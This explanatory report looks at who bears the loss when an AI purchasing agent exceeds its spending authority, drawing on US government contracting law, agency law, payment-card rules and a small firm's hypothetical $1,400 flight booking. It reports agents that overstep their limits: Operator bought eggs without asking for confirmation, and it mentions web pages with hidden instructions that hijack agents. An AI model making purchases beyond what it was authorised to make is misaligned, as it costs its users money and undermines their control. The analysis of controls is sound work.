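In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter accepted that the farmers reasonably believed they had insurance, and assumed they could have recovered from a private company. But he wrote that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority, even if the representative doesn't know it either. Courts must observe the conditions Congress sets for payment from the Treasury. Congress had also provided that publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, gives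 everyone legal notice of it.

Justice Jackson, in dissent, thought it absurd to assume that farmers knew what was in the Federal Register, or even that it existed. He wrote that a farmer who kept up with it would never have time to plant crops. The majority had repeated an old saying that people must "turn square corners" when they deal with the government, and Jackson saw no reason why the government should not have to do the same.

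If a local committee could bind the Treasury by misreading a regulation, officials could in effect spend money on terms that nobody with authority had approved. But the farmers told the committee the relevant fact, got the wrong answer, and bore the loss. The rule protects public money by putting the risk of officials' mistakes on people who are often badly placed to check what officials tell them.

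Courts soften the rule slightly by recognizing implied actual authority. In *H. Landau & Co. v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court accepted that an official may have unwritten authority to bind the government when that authority is integral to the official's duties. For example, someone whose job is to find storage for seized goods might have implied authority to agree to a storage fee.

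Implied authority helps sellers less than apparent authority would. It depends on what the official's job actually included, so a seller who reasonably guesses wrong still loses. It also fails when a contract reserves the power to someone else. In *Winter v. Cath-dr/Balti Joint Venture* (2007), a contractor had followed a Navy project manager's instructions to change the work. The same appeals court found that the manager had no implied authority, because the contract allowed only the contracting officer to approve changes.

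### Why the firm can't claim the same protection

*Merrill* rests on two features of government that a ten-person firm lacks. Agencies spend public money on conditions set by Congress, and they give legal notice of their rules by publishing them in the Federal Register. A seller gets no such notice of a $200 limit in the settings of the firm's AI agent.

Giving the agent a working card weakens the firm's position. The seller sees an account in the firm's name, a card that clears and perhaps ten earlier orders that the firm paid for. These all come from the firm, so they can support a reasonable belief that the purchase is authorized. The agent's own message claiming permission adds nothing, because it doesn't come from the firm.

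An AI agent may be legally unable to have authority at all. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute that US courts often rely on, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent must agree to act for the principal (quoted in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, 2026). According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, and its malfunctions have the same legal consequences as those of any other tool, even if nobody anticipated them.

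If that view is right, the agent's order is the firm's own, as if the owner had placed it. A spending limit then has little if any legal force against a seller who doesn't know about it. If courts instead treated the AI agent like a human agent, apparent authority would usually bind the firm anyway.

The classification matters more between the user and the provider. Human agents owe their principals loyalty and care, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Association points out that an AI agent outside agency law might owe none of these duties. The bankers, technology companies and consumer advocates the Association gathered in the fall of 2025 disagreed about whether the traditional rules apply to software.

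### Laws written for automated contracts

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract by dealing with someone else's electronic agent. So the firm can't escape a purchase merely because no human at either company looked at it.

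Section 14 doesn't cover an electronic agent that exceeds its instructions. The statute's official comments address this much as the Restatement does, by treating the program as a tool and holding its user generally responsible for the results. They also say that courts may need to reconsider this approach if software gains the ability to act autonomously, which it arguably now has.

The statute lets individuals undo some errors they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent. The system must have given them no chance to prevent or correct the error, and they must give prompt notice and return what they received. A shopper who types 12 boxes instead of 2 on a site with no confirmation page could use this rule. It fits poorly when the shopper's own AI agent makes the error, because the agent isn't an individual. Most checkouts also have a confirmation page, which the agent will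 have clicked through.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unexpected purchases more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Article 8 then makes an exception. The other party may not rely on the action if two conditions hold:

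- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it

The second condition matters most. A shop should suspect a mistake if a ten-person firm's agent orders 4,000 chairs, but an airline would have no reason to suspect one if the agent bought two tickets. The Model Law also has no force until a country enacts it.

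US contract law reaches a similar result through the doctrine of mistake, which can release a buyer if the seller had reason to know of the error. This test is harder to apply when the seller also uses software, because nobody at the seller may have known of the error. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program in Singapore sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program and let the trades stand. That approach makes sense for a fixed program whose author chose the prices, but it works less well for an AI agent, whose developers never considered the particular sale.

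Europe has no general rule on AI agents that exceed a spending limit, but EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, and since June 2026 online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their sites. Someone whose agent bought the wrong headphones can therefore return them without having to argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The right doesn't cover air tickets or purchases by firms.

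New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation under them for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for the price of an unwanted flight.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a draft statement on AI liability in January 2026. It starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so a person or company has to be responsible. Under UK payment law, the test is whether the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Banks can contract out of some of that law's protections when the customer is a business, unless it is a micro-enterprise. A micro-enterprise must have fewer than ten people, so a ten-person firm can lose those protections.

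### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent that could use a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, for $31.43 including delivery and fees. Fowler hadn't asked it to buy anything, and Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed.

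Instacart received an ordinary order from Fowler's account, paid with a card Fowler had saved there, so it had no reason to doubt it. Under the rules above, Fowler was probably bound. The amount was too small for anyone to litigate, but the same failure could have happened with a $1,400 purchase.

A shopper whose AI agent exceeds its authority is more likely to call the bank than a lawyer. US consumer law limits what people owe for unauthorized charges, but the test for whether a charge is unauthorized differs between credit and debit cards.

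| | Consumer credit card (Regulation Z) | Consumer debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| When a charge is unauthorized | The person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority | The person who made the transfer had no actual authority |
| Main obstacle for a user of an AI agent | Apparent authority is enough to make the charge authorized | A person the consumer gave the card or login to counts as authorized until the consumer tells the bank otherwise |
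| Most the consumer owes if the charge is unauthorized | $50 | $50 if reported within two days of discovery, $500 if reported within 60 days, and no limit after that |
| Who must prove authorization | Card issuer | Bank |

The debit test looks more generous to cardholders because it ignores apparent authority, but they lose most of that benefit when they hand someone their card. If a woman lends a friend her debit card to buy $50 of groceries and the friend spends $300, she owes the whole $300. An AI agent that buys eggs when asked only to find them looks a lot like the friend.

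Under both tests, a charge also counts as authorized if the cardholder benefited from it. The Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. The court held that the cardholder could not claim unauthorized use.

Both regulations refer to use by another person. If the AI agent is only a tool, no other person used the card, and the consumer made the purchase. If courts treat the agent as a person, the consumer gave it the card. Either way, the consumer seems to bear the loss. The Association nevertheless considers it unclear whether giving an AI agent access triggers these exceptions, and the doubt is greatest when an attacker has taken control of the agent. Debit card law protects a consumer when a criminal obtains the card or login by fraud or robbery, but a web page with hidden instructions can redirect an agent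 without anyone obtaining the card.

The ten-person firm has less protection. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. The $50 limit on credit card liability does apply to business cards, but an organization with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up. A small firm that gives everyone a card might do this without noticing.

### What banks and card networks said in 2026

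In January, the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned that banks might unwittingly take on the risk that AI agents get transactions wrong. It noted that kitchen staff can catch an AI system's mistaken order for 260 chicken nuggets, but nobody may catch it if another AI system fulfills the order and charges the customer. In June, Pape (2026) reported that, according to two industry leaders, banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

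By November, several large banks had rewritten their terms to put the risk on customers. Citibank's new terms treat everything an outside company's AI agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, as 송 reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens also changed their terms. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), the changes at major banks make customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants.

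Since November 24, Wells Fargo "may" treat requests submitted through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it can block some tools (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026).

Citibank's terms can't remove all of a consumer's rights, because federal law voids any agreement to waive the debit card protections. If a hacked agent's transfer is legally unauthorized, the wording shouldn't change that, although it may discourage customers from complaining. Business customers have no equivalent protection, so the wording matters more to the ten-person firm.

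The firm should also check whether its bank recognizes its approval rules. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which covers business accounts, did not apply two-signature requirements to electronic transfers. It treated anyone with actual or apparent authority as the customer's representative and made the customer responsible for that person's transactions, including unintended ones, unless the law prohibited this. Even if a firm required both its owner and its office manager to approve every large payment, the bank could accept an electronic instruction from either one alone.

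The card networks have been more accommodating, at least in their stated plans. According to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026), Visa will judge disputes about agents' purchases as it usually does, by whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Jack Forestell of Visa conceded that this might change if the consumer and merchant both did their part and "something happened in the middle." The eggs are such a case. Visa's answer is to prevent such cases by collecting better data, which doesn't settle who pays when one occurs.

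Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, also emphasized prevention. In Umoh (2026), *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, he prioritizes knowing which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and having a person who can refuse.

American Express has gone further and promised to cover some of the losses. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the planned terms for US credit cards:

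- the AI agent must be registered with the company
- the agent must have sent American Express a record of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder has authenticated
- the purchase must deviate from that record
- the cardholder must first try to return the purchase, where possible

The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. It may not apply to requests too subjective to verify, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

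When American Express announced the plan in April, it said the protection would come later. By November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* was describing American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The promise may have cost the company little at the time. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about purchases by AI agents as actual transactions.

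### The $1,400 flights

Suppose an employee of the ten-person firm asks the AI agent to look into flights for two people to a trade fair. The agent finds nonrefundable tickets for $700 each and buys both with the card saved in the firm's airline account. The $1,400 total requires the owner's approval, but the agent doesn't ask for it. The owner discovers the charge the next morning.

The owner should first check whether there is still time to cancel. US rules generally require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours, provided the ticket was booked directly with the airline at least a week before departure. If it is too late to cancel, whether the owner is bound depends mainly on what the seller knew.

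| Situation | Does the firm owe the $1,400? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The seller saw the limit | Probably not | It could not reasonably believe that the firm had approved the purchase |
| The seller did not see the limit | Almost certainly | The firm supplied the account and the card |
| The firm disputes the charge on a business credit card | Probably | Apparent authority makes the charge authorized |
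| The firm disputes the charge on a business debit card | Probably | The bank's terms apply, and Regulation E does not |
| American Express' planned protection applies | The card company covers it | The purchase differs from the authenticated record |
| A federal employee without authority made the booking | The government normally would not | Only actual authority binds the government |

As an example of the first row, the owner emails a travel agency in January to say that the owner's AI agent may book up to $200 alone and that anything above $1,000 needs the owner's written approval. In March the AI agent orders tickets for more than $1,000, and the agency books them without that approval. The agency can't claim it reasonably believed the AI agent had the authority to order them. Treating the AI agent as a tool would probably give the same result, because the agency had reason to know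 that the order was a mistake.

An airline that sells to thousands of firms is unlikely to read such an email, so the limit would have to reach its checkout in a form that software can read. Google's AP2 might not do this, because the merchant doesn't have to see the mandate that contains the dollar limit. If the purchase goes through AP2, the wallet should refuse to release the payment because $1,400 exceeds the mandate, and there would then be no purchase to dispute. Paying with a card saved in an airline account bypasses this check.

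The American Express terms would help only if the agent had sent a usable record. "Do not spend more than $200 without approval" is easy to check against a $1,400 charge. If the record read "find good flights for the trade fair," the parties would argue over whether "find" included buying, and perhaps over what counted as "good."

The firm may also have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on its contract. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims of this kind, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and most online services require arbitration. A firm that has lost $1,400 has much the same reasons not to pursue a claim.

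### Where the loss should fall

American lawmakers have not settled the question. In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster worried about whether there was enough legal certainty for cases in which an agent's payment "goes off the rails," according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). At a House hearing on December 2, the payments company FIS urged Congress to apply the existing rules of whichever payment system the agent uses, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). This would be easy to adopt, but the same mistake would then cost the user different amounts on different cards. The Association also expects some agents to use newer payment systems, such as ones based on cryptocurrency, which may have fewer protections.

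#### The seller

A private version of the *Merrill* rule would let the firm publish its agent's limit and refuse any purchase above it. The best argument for this is that the seller is the last party able to stop the sale. Jackson's objection that no farmer reads the Federal Register is also much weaker here, because a checkout system can look up a limit in milliseconds before every order.

The cost of building that check would fall unevenly. Suppose one agent order in 5,000 exceeds its limit and causes a $300 loss, or 6 cents per order on average. A check that costs 1 cent and catches 90% of these orders saves the seller a net 4.4 cents. If the seller must spend $2,000 to set it up, it needs about 45,000 agent orders to recover the money. An airline would get there quickly, but a neighborhood printer never would. (All of these inputs are invented.)

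The rule would also let buyers wait to see whether they still wanted a purchase before deciding whether to honor it. The firm could approve the tickets if the trade fair went ahead and disown them if it didn't. The government can do this too, but it buys so much that sellers tolerate the risk. Sellers might refuse orders from a small firm's AI agent. The rule would be fairer if it applied only to sellers that had agreed to accept machine-readable limits, and if the firm had to object within a day or so.

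#### The user

Current law mostly leaves the loss with the user, and there is a decent case for this. The user chose the agent, benefits from its work and decides how much money it can access. If the firm had given the agent a card that declined any charge above $200, the $1,400 payment to the airline would have failed whatever the law said about authority. Kiplinger similarly recommends a separate account with a limited balance. A user who bears the loss has a reason to take these precautions, and sellers can fill orders without investigating each one.

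Users can limit the damage, but they can't fix the agent. Fowler couldn't repair whatever made Operator skip its confirmation step. By this reasoning, Citibank's terms are the hardest to defend, because they hold customers responsible even when someone has hacked another company's agent. Customers can revoke the agent's access once they know about the attack, but by then the money may be gone.

#### The provider

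A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. The provider can find the fault, correct it for every customer, and spread the cost. With the invented figures above, 6 cents per order would cover the losses, while a single $1,400 mistake could use up nearly half the ten-person firm's monthly budget.

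The main difficulty is telling an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. If one order in 500 led to a false claim for $100, those claims would cost 20 cents per order, more than three times as much as the real mistakes. Providers would then raise prices or ask for approval more often. Users might also set their limits carelessly if someone else covered the losses.

American Express' terms suggest a way around this, although it is a card company and not a provider. American Express would pay only if a purchase deviated from a record that the cardholder authenticated beforehand. A provider could accept liability on the same basis, paying for the flights if the record contained the firm's $200 limit. The firm would bear the loss if it had asked for "good flights" and set no limit. A seller that received the limit and ignored it would have to return the money.

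This seems better than putting every loss on one party, but it depends on a record that neither the user nor the provider can alter afterward. In September, six banks called for purchases by AI agents to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). A large company could write this division of losses into its contract with a provider now. The ten-person firm will probably have to accept the standard terms, so before connecting a card, it should read what the provider promises when the agent exceeds a limit.

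## Approving an unauthorized purchase afterward

The owner who finds a $1,400 charge for flights may be annoyed that the AI agent didn't ask but still want the flights. Federal agencies handle the same situation through ratification, in which someone who had the authority to make a commitment approves it after someone without that authority has made it. Until then the government generally isn't bound, so the seller's payment can depend on whether the commitment is ratified.

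### From the employee's statement to the decision

The General Services Administration's rule, *501.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, lays out the steps:

1. The employee who made the commitment hands over the records and writes a statement of facts. It explains why they skipped the normal procedure, why they chose that seller, whom else they considered, what they ordered and at what price, which appropriation would pay, and how much of the work is done.
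2. A contracting officer compares the facts with the conditions for ratification and recommends for or against it. Someone also has to propose a way to prevent a repeat.
3. The agency's lawyers say whether they agree.
4. The head of the contracting activity, who runs an agency's buying organization, approves the request in writing or returns it with an explanation.

The head of the contracting activity keeps a file of every request and response, and the inspector general can read it. If the employee is no longer available to explain, someone else can start the request.

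Agencies differ on who may approve an unauthorized purchase. The FAR lets agencies delegate the decision as far down as the chief of the contracting office, but the General Services Administration doesn't delegate it at all. Under the Education Department's *3401.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, the chief decides cases up to $25,000 and the head of the contracting activity decides larger ones. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, also divides cases at $25,000, but the larger ones go to the agency's senior procurement executive. A chief who prepared the findings on a case may not also approve it.

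### Seven conditions become six

In the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments* lists seven conditions for ratification, while section 1.405 of the rewritten text on the *FAR Overhaul* pages lists six.

| Condition | Codified text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benefit | The government accepted the goods or services, or has obtained or will obtain a benefit | The government accepted the goods or services, or received a benefit |
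| 2. Authority | The ratifying official has the power to make contracts | Same |
| 3. Otherwise proper | The contract would have been proper if an authorized officer had made it | Same |
| 4. Price | The reviewing officer finds the price fair and reasonable | Same |
| 5. Advice | The officer recommends payment and lawyers concur, unless agency procedures expressly excuse the lawyers | The officer recommends payment and lawyers concur |
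| 6. Funds | Money is available now and was available at the time of the commitment | Same |
| 7. Agency limits | The ratification meets any other limits in agency procedures | No such condition |

The change to the first condition could affect anything an employee orders in advance. Suppose someone without authority books a training course for next spring. The future course counts as a benefit under the codified text, but under the rewrite an official would have to argue that the government has already received something, such as a reserved seat.

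The Environmental Protection Agency's rule requires its lawyers' agreement only in difficult or unusual cases. The codified text permits this, but the rewrite's change to the fifth condition does not.

The sixth condition is easy to misread as requiring only that money be available at the time of ratification. The Small Business Administration (SBA) made this mistake, according to SBA OIG's *The SBA's Ratification Process Could Lead to Possible Anti-Deficiency Act Violations* (2012). The agency's contract for postage meters expired on September 30, 2010, but it kept using the meters for another year, which created four unauthorized commitments worth $14,832. The staff who ratified them confirmed that money was available at ratification, but not that it had been available when the commitments were made. They had used the same template for all 145 of the agency's recent ratifications, worth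 about $582,000.

Ratification, in GAO's words, "relates back to the time when the ratified act was done." The purchase is treated as if an authorized officer had signed for it that day, which the officer could not lawfully have done if the account was empty.

The SBA's chief financial officer replied that the month-end balances for the year had been sufficient, and that an agency with about $600 million for operations could hardly run short of such small sums. The inspector general rejected this. Congress had funded the agency that year through seven temporary spending laws, so a sufficient balance at the end of a month did not prove that there had been one earlier in the month. The money probably existed, but the file contained no proof of it.

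### Commitments nobody can ratify

If a legal defect rules out ratification, the General Services Administration can still pay the reasonable value of what it received. For example, if an employee agreed to pay $9,000 for a repair worth $7,500, the contractor could recover $7,500 with the lawyers' approval but would have no claim to the other $1,500. The rewritten FAR also cites the general statute on claims against the government and a procedure for extraordinary relief.

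Poor records can prevent ratification. VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Unauthorized Commitments Within VA* (2014) describes six Department of Veterans Affairs cardholders who spent about $5.4 million on conferences, potentially without authority. The department could not ratify $5.2 million of that spending because the records did not contain enough information to assess it. If an agency refuses to ratify and pay, the seller can try to collect from the employee.

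### How often it happens

Most available counts of unauthorized commitments come from agencies where inspectors general had found a problem, so they don't give a typical rate. SBA OIG's *The SBA's 417 Unauthorized Commitments Impacted Mission-Related Services and Increased Costs* (2013) counted 417 unauthorized commitments worth more than $1.4 million between November 2010 and May 2012, far more than at six agencies of similar size. About a third had gone through ratification by the end of that period.

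The VA's problem was larger, though its auditors and management disagreed on how large. VA OIG estimated about 15,600 potential unauthorized commitments worth $85.6 million in fiscal years 2012 and 2013, or nearly 5% of the value of card purchases above the micro-purchase threshold. The auditors extrapolated from 14 cases in a sample of 106, taking the low end of their range for 2012 and doubling it to cover both years. VA management's review found at most $6.4 million of possible cases for 2013, compared with the auditors' $42.8 million, but it left out cardholders who had warrants and exceeded them. One such cardholder with a $100,000 limit made 18 purchases above it, worth about $4.6 million, over nearly ten months before anyone noticed.

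Ratification can be slow. The VA's internal reviewers had identified 156 unauthorized commitments from fiscal years 2010 to 2012, and 95 still awaited ratification in August 2013. Fourteen of those had been waiting since fiscal year 2010, which was almost three years or more. Many of the sellers had probably been paid straight away even though ratification was pending, because the purchases were on cards. The department had no deadline for finishing a ratification. VA OIG calls the individual reviews resource-intensive but gives no cost for one.

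Agencies also skip the procedure. State Department OIG's *Audit of Selected Contractor Requests for Equitable Adjustment* (2025) examined 30 requests from contractors for more money or time on five embassy and consulate projects. Fourteen, worth $2.4 million, arose from unauthorized commitments. In one, a contractor asked whether the government wanted extra fire-protection monitoring, and the project director wrote back recommending it. The contractor did the work and billed for it. Contracting officers approved payment in all 14 cases, but nobody submitted them for ratification, which the department requires above $1,000.

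### Approval by conduct

Those contractors might have won in court anyway. A court or appeals board can't ratify a commitment itself, but it can find that the government has already done so, even if officials ignored the FAR's procedure. *Express and Implicit Ratification in Federal Contracting* (Rawat, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens without formal approval.

Implied ratification by an individual occurs when an official with authority to contract knows, or should know, about an unauthorized commitment and lets it continue. One agency decided not to renew its security software but kept using it for nine more months. The contracting officer knew for five of those months and did nothing. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears contractors' disputes with civilian agencies, awarded the seller the price of the entire renewal period.

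Institutional ratification occurs when the agency as a whole seeks and accepts the benefits of an unauthorized deal. In a 2003 case, the Court of Federal Claims held an agency to a contract it had tried to get out of after acknowledging it repeatedly, using the contractor's services for more than a year and paying over $16 million. Someone with the power to ratify must still have known, or had reason to know, about the unauthorized promise. Otherwise junior employees could bind the government by using what they had ordered.

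The VA used this doctrine as an administrative shortcut. Its lawyers concluded in 2012 that tens of thousands of drug orders since 1995 had been unauthorized, but that a court would probably consider them ratified because the department had received and paid for the drugs. In December 2012 the VA approved nearly 9,700 later orders in bulk, worth almost $3.9 million. It accepted prices 9.3% above the manufacturers' list price to wholesalers as fair, although VA OIG pointed to evidence that vendors were offering significant discounts off that price. Courts developed the doctrine to stop the government from keeping goods without paying for them, so it doesn't excuse an agency from checking the prices it paid.

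Private law starts from similar ideas. Under chapter 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can ratify by saying so or by conduct that reasonably implies consent, such as keeping the goods and using them. Three limits are relevant to a firm that buys through an AI agent:

- Ratification doesn't bind a principal who was unaware of the material facts. An owner who approves "flights to the trade fair" without learning that they are nonrefundable may not have ratified that term, unless the owner knew the details were missing and went ahead anyway.
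- The principal must accept or reject the whole transaction. The owner can't approve the fare and refuse the baggage fee.
- Ratification can come too late. If an employee buys fire insurance without authority, the firm can't wait for a fire and then approve the policy.

These rules may not apply to an AI agent. If a court treats the agent's order as the firm's own, the firm has nothing to ratify as far as the seller is concerned.

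### The $1,400 flights

Suppose the firm had already spent $2,100 of the $3,000 for March when its AI agent bought the two tickets. The table applies the six conditions in the rewritten text.

| Condition | The flights | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The firm has the tickets, but nobody has flown yet | Arguable, though the codified text would clearly allow it |
| Authority | The owner may approve purchases above $1,000 | Yes |
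| Otherwise proper | The trade fair is a real business need | Yes, apart from the money |
| Price | Similar flights cost about $700 that day | Yes |
| Advice | The office manager recommends keeping them; the firm has no lawyer | Roughly |
| Funds | The firm had $900 left under its cap | No |

The purchase brings the month's total to $3,500, so it fails the funds condition even if the owner likes the flights. Waiting until April, when the budget could cover the tickets, doesn't help because the condition also requires the money to have been available in March. An owner who points to the firm's $40,000 in the bank is making the same argument the SBA made about its $600 million.

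One $700 ticket would have been under the cap, but the owner can't ratify only half of the booking. The airline might agree to cancel one ticket, but that would be a new arrangement.

The comparison is weaker once a purchase has failed the funds condition. A federal official can't fix a shortage by ratifying the purchase, because only Congress can provide more money, but the firm's owner set the cap and can change it. And if a federal agency refuses to ratify, the seller may go unpaid, whereas the firm almost certainly owes the airline $1,400 whether or not the owner approves. The funds condition can therefore affect what the firm does first and what it records, but not whether it pays. If the firm can still cancel for free, it should. If it can't, the owner should log the flights as a $500 overrun, and perhaps take $500 off April's cap, instead of marking them "approved" as though the cap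 had never applied.

### A procedure for AI agents

The firm needs a much shorter version of the federal procedure, mainly because the chance to undo a purchase may last only a day.

The alert about an unauthorized purchase should come from the ledger or the card, because an agent that didn't realize it needed approval won't report that it bought without it. A program that compared each charge with the buyer's limit would have caught the VA cardholder's first purchase above $100,000 rather than the eighteenth. For the flights, the alert should give the price, the seller, the amount left under the cap when the agent booked, and the cancellation deadline.

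Logs can supply most of the statement of facts that the federal process requires, including the original request, the other flights the agent looked at, and the terms it accepted. The agent can also explain why it didn't ask for approval first, but the owner should verify that explanation before relying on it.

While the purchase is on hold awaiting a decision, the ledger should count the full $1,400 against the cap and nobody should use what was bought. The Army's purchase-card guide, in *14-2. Unauthorized Commitments and Ratification*, describes a vendor that mistakes a request for information for an order and ships the item, which the recipient accepts instead of sending back. An AI agent that emails ten suppliers for quotes could easily cause the same mistake, so whoever opens the firm's mail should be able to see that a box is on hold.

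The agent must not approve its own purchase, and a second agent working from the same instructions should not approve it either. The owner decides on the flights because they cost more than $1,000, while the office manager could decide on a $640 chair if it fitted under the cap. It is also worth having one person prepare the findings and another approve them, as the Environmental Protection Agency does. If the owner asked for the flights, the office manager can at least check the fare and the balance.

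**The log should record why the firm approved the purchase.** One sentence is enough if it gives a reason that a later reader can check, such as "We need to be at the fair and fares have since risen to $850." Writing only "OK" is not enough. The log should also record what the firm changed, as the General Services Administration requires. Here the firm might remove the saved card from its airline account.

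Before approving the purchase, the owner should consider which claims the approval might give up. Telling the airline or the bank that the flights are fine would probably end any dispute over the charge, and it could weaken a claim against the agent's provider. If the firm keeps the tickets only because it can't return them, the log should record that reason.

### What silence should mean

Suppose the alert arrives while the owner is on a plane, and the cancellation window closes before they land. The firm has to choose a default in advance. Let:

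- q be the chance that the owner would have approved the purchase
- L be the loss from keeping a purchase the owner didn't want
- r be the cost of undoing one that the owner did want

Canceling by default is better when:

(1 − q)·L > q·r, which means q < L / (L + r)

If unwanted flights would waste $1,400 and rebooking wanted ones would cost an extra $200, the firm should cancel unless the owner approves more than 87.5% of such purchases. Now take an $85 toner order that pushed the month over its cap. The firm will use the toner eventually, so keeping it wastes perhaps $5, while returning it and ordering again costs $10. Here the firm should keep the toner if the owner would approve it more than a third of the time. (These costs are invented.)

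An owner who keeps the toner without making a decision still hasn't approved the purchase. The owner may never have read the alert, and participants in Yan's study let through many unrequested actions even when they had to click. These problems outweigh the best argument for treating silence as approval, which is that owners are busy and most exceptions are harmless. The log should show "no decision" until a person makes one, and the agent should not be able to cite the purchase as a precedent.

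If the owner knows about the flights, says nothing and lets two employees take them, the firm will have a hard time convincing the seller or a court that it never agreed. An owner who objects should tell the seller promptly and leave the tickets unused.

### Whether easy approval weakens the limits

The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids agencies from using ratification in a way that encourages unauthorized commitments. The rewrite of the regulation drops that prohibition and says only that agencies should act to avoid the need for ratifications.

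The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. In November 2011 the VA's health service told its pharmacy staff to stop making the improper drug orders. The 9,700 orders it later approved in bulk were all made in the nine months after that instruction. The bulk approval came too late to have caused them, but the staff had seen the department pay for such orders for 16 years. VA OIG put more of the blame on weak controls, though it also criticized the department for using bulk approval as an easy substitute for fixing them.

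A clearer problem is that people are more likely to approve a purchase once the money is spent. Suppose the owner would approve 60% of proposed trips in advance, but 90% once the firm holds nonrefundable tickets. An employee who wants to travel then has a better chance of approval if the agent books first. One remedy, suggested by the third federal condition, is to ask whether the owner would have approved the trip at that price the day before it was booked.

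An AI agent could learn the same lesson without wanting anything. If it keeps a memory of past purchases and finds "$1,400 flights, approved," it may infer that the owner doesn't mind such bookings. A provider that trained its agents on which purchases customers keep could reward unauthorized purchases across all its customers. The firm can reduce the first risk by recording separately that the agent exceeded its limit and that the firm kept the tickets, and by giving the agent both records. Only the provider can address the risk from training.

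Making ratification painful is a poor answer because people then avoid it. SBA OIG's *SBA's Use of Vendors Without a Contract* (2021) found that the agency had made 34,030 payments without a contract, worth $10.8 million, to three vendors that handled foreclosed properties. The arrangement began with small jobs and became routine. The inspector general wanted the agency to ratify the payments, but management refused, arguing among other things that nearly all of them were under $10,000 and that borrowers ultimately owed the fees. The average payment was $317. At three hours of staff time each, ratifying the payments separately would have taken about 49 working years.

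The firm can use a short form for small purchases as long as each purchase gets its own entry in the log. If the owner finds four late approvals for toner, all with good reasons, the monthly cap is probably too low, and the owner should raise it before the next order.

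## Withdrawing authority and assigning responsibility

If the owner of the ten-person firm keeps finding purchases that nobody wanted, they may have to stop the AI agent from buying, at least until someone works out what is going wrong.

### Suspending and ending a warrant

Under the rewritten Part 1 on the *FAR Overhaul* pages, an agency head ends a contracting officer's appointment by letter, unless the certificate provides for automatic termination. Typical reasons are reassignment, leaving the job and unsatisfactory performance. The agency can't make the termination retroactive.

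The rule against backdating a termination likely exists because sellers could otherwise put little trust in a warrant. Suppose an officer signs a $300,000 contract on Monday and the agency ends the appointment on Tuesday. If the agency could backdate the termination to Sunday, it could escape any contract it regretted by dismissing the officer who signed it.

Air Force officers who lost their warrants because they resigned or changed jobs can ask for reinstatement. The appointing official assesses them and records the reasons for the decision. Officers whose warrants were terminated for cause must instead qualify for a new appointment, which requires a new board if the warrant is unlimited.

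The Air Force also keeps an electronic record of each warrant, which staff mark as active or inactive. The paper certificate doesn't change when the record does. A contractor who saw a certificate in March may not know that the agency ended the appointment in May. The contractor bears most of that risk because apparent authority doesn't bind the government.

### The 2025 card freeze

In early 2025 the government withdrew small-purchase authority from most of the people who had it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had counted about 4.6 million active government card accounts, including travel and fleet cards, with about $40 billion in spending in fiscal year 2024. In February the General Services Administration, which manages the card contracts, began cutting most limits to $1, starting with a handful of agencies. A $1 limit blocks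 nearly every purchase but leaves the account open, so an agency can restore the cardholder's authority without issuing a new card.

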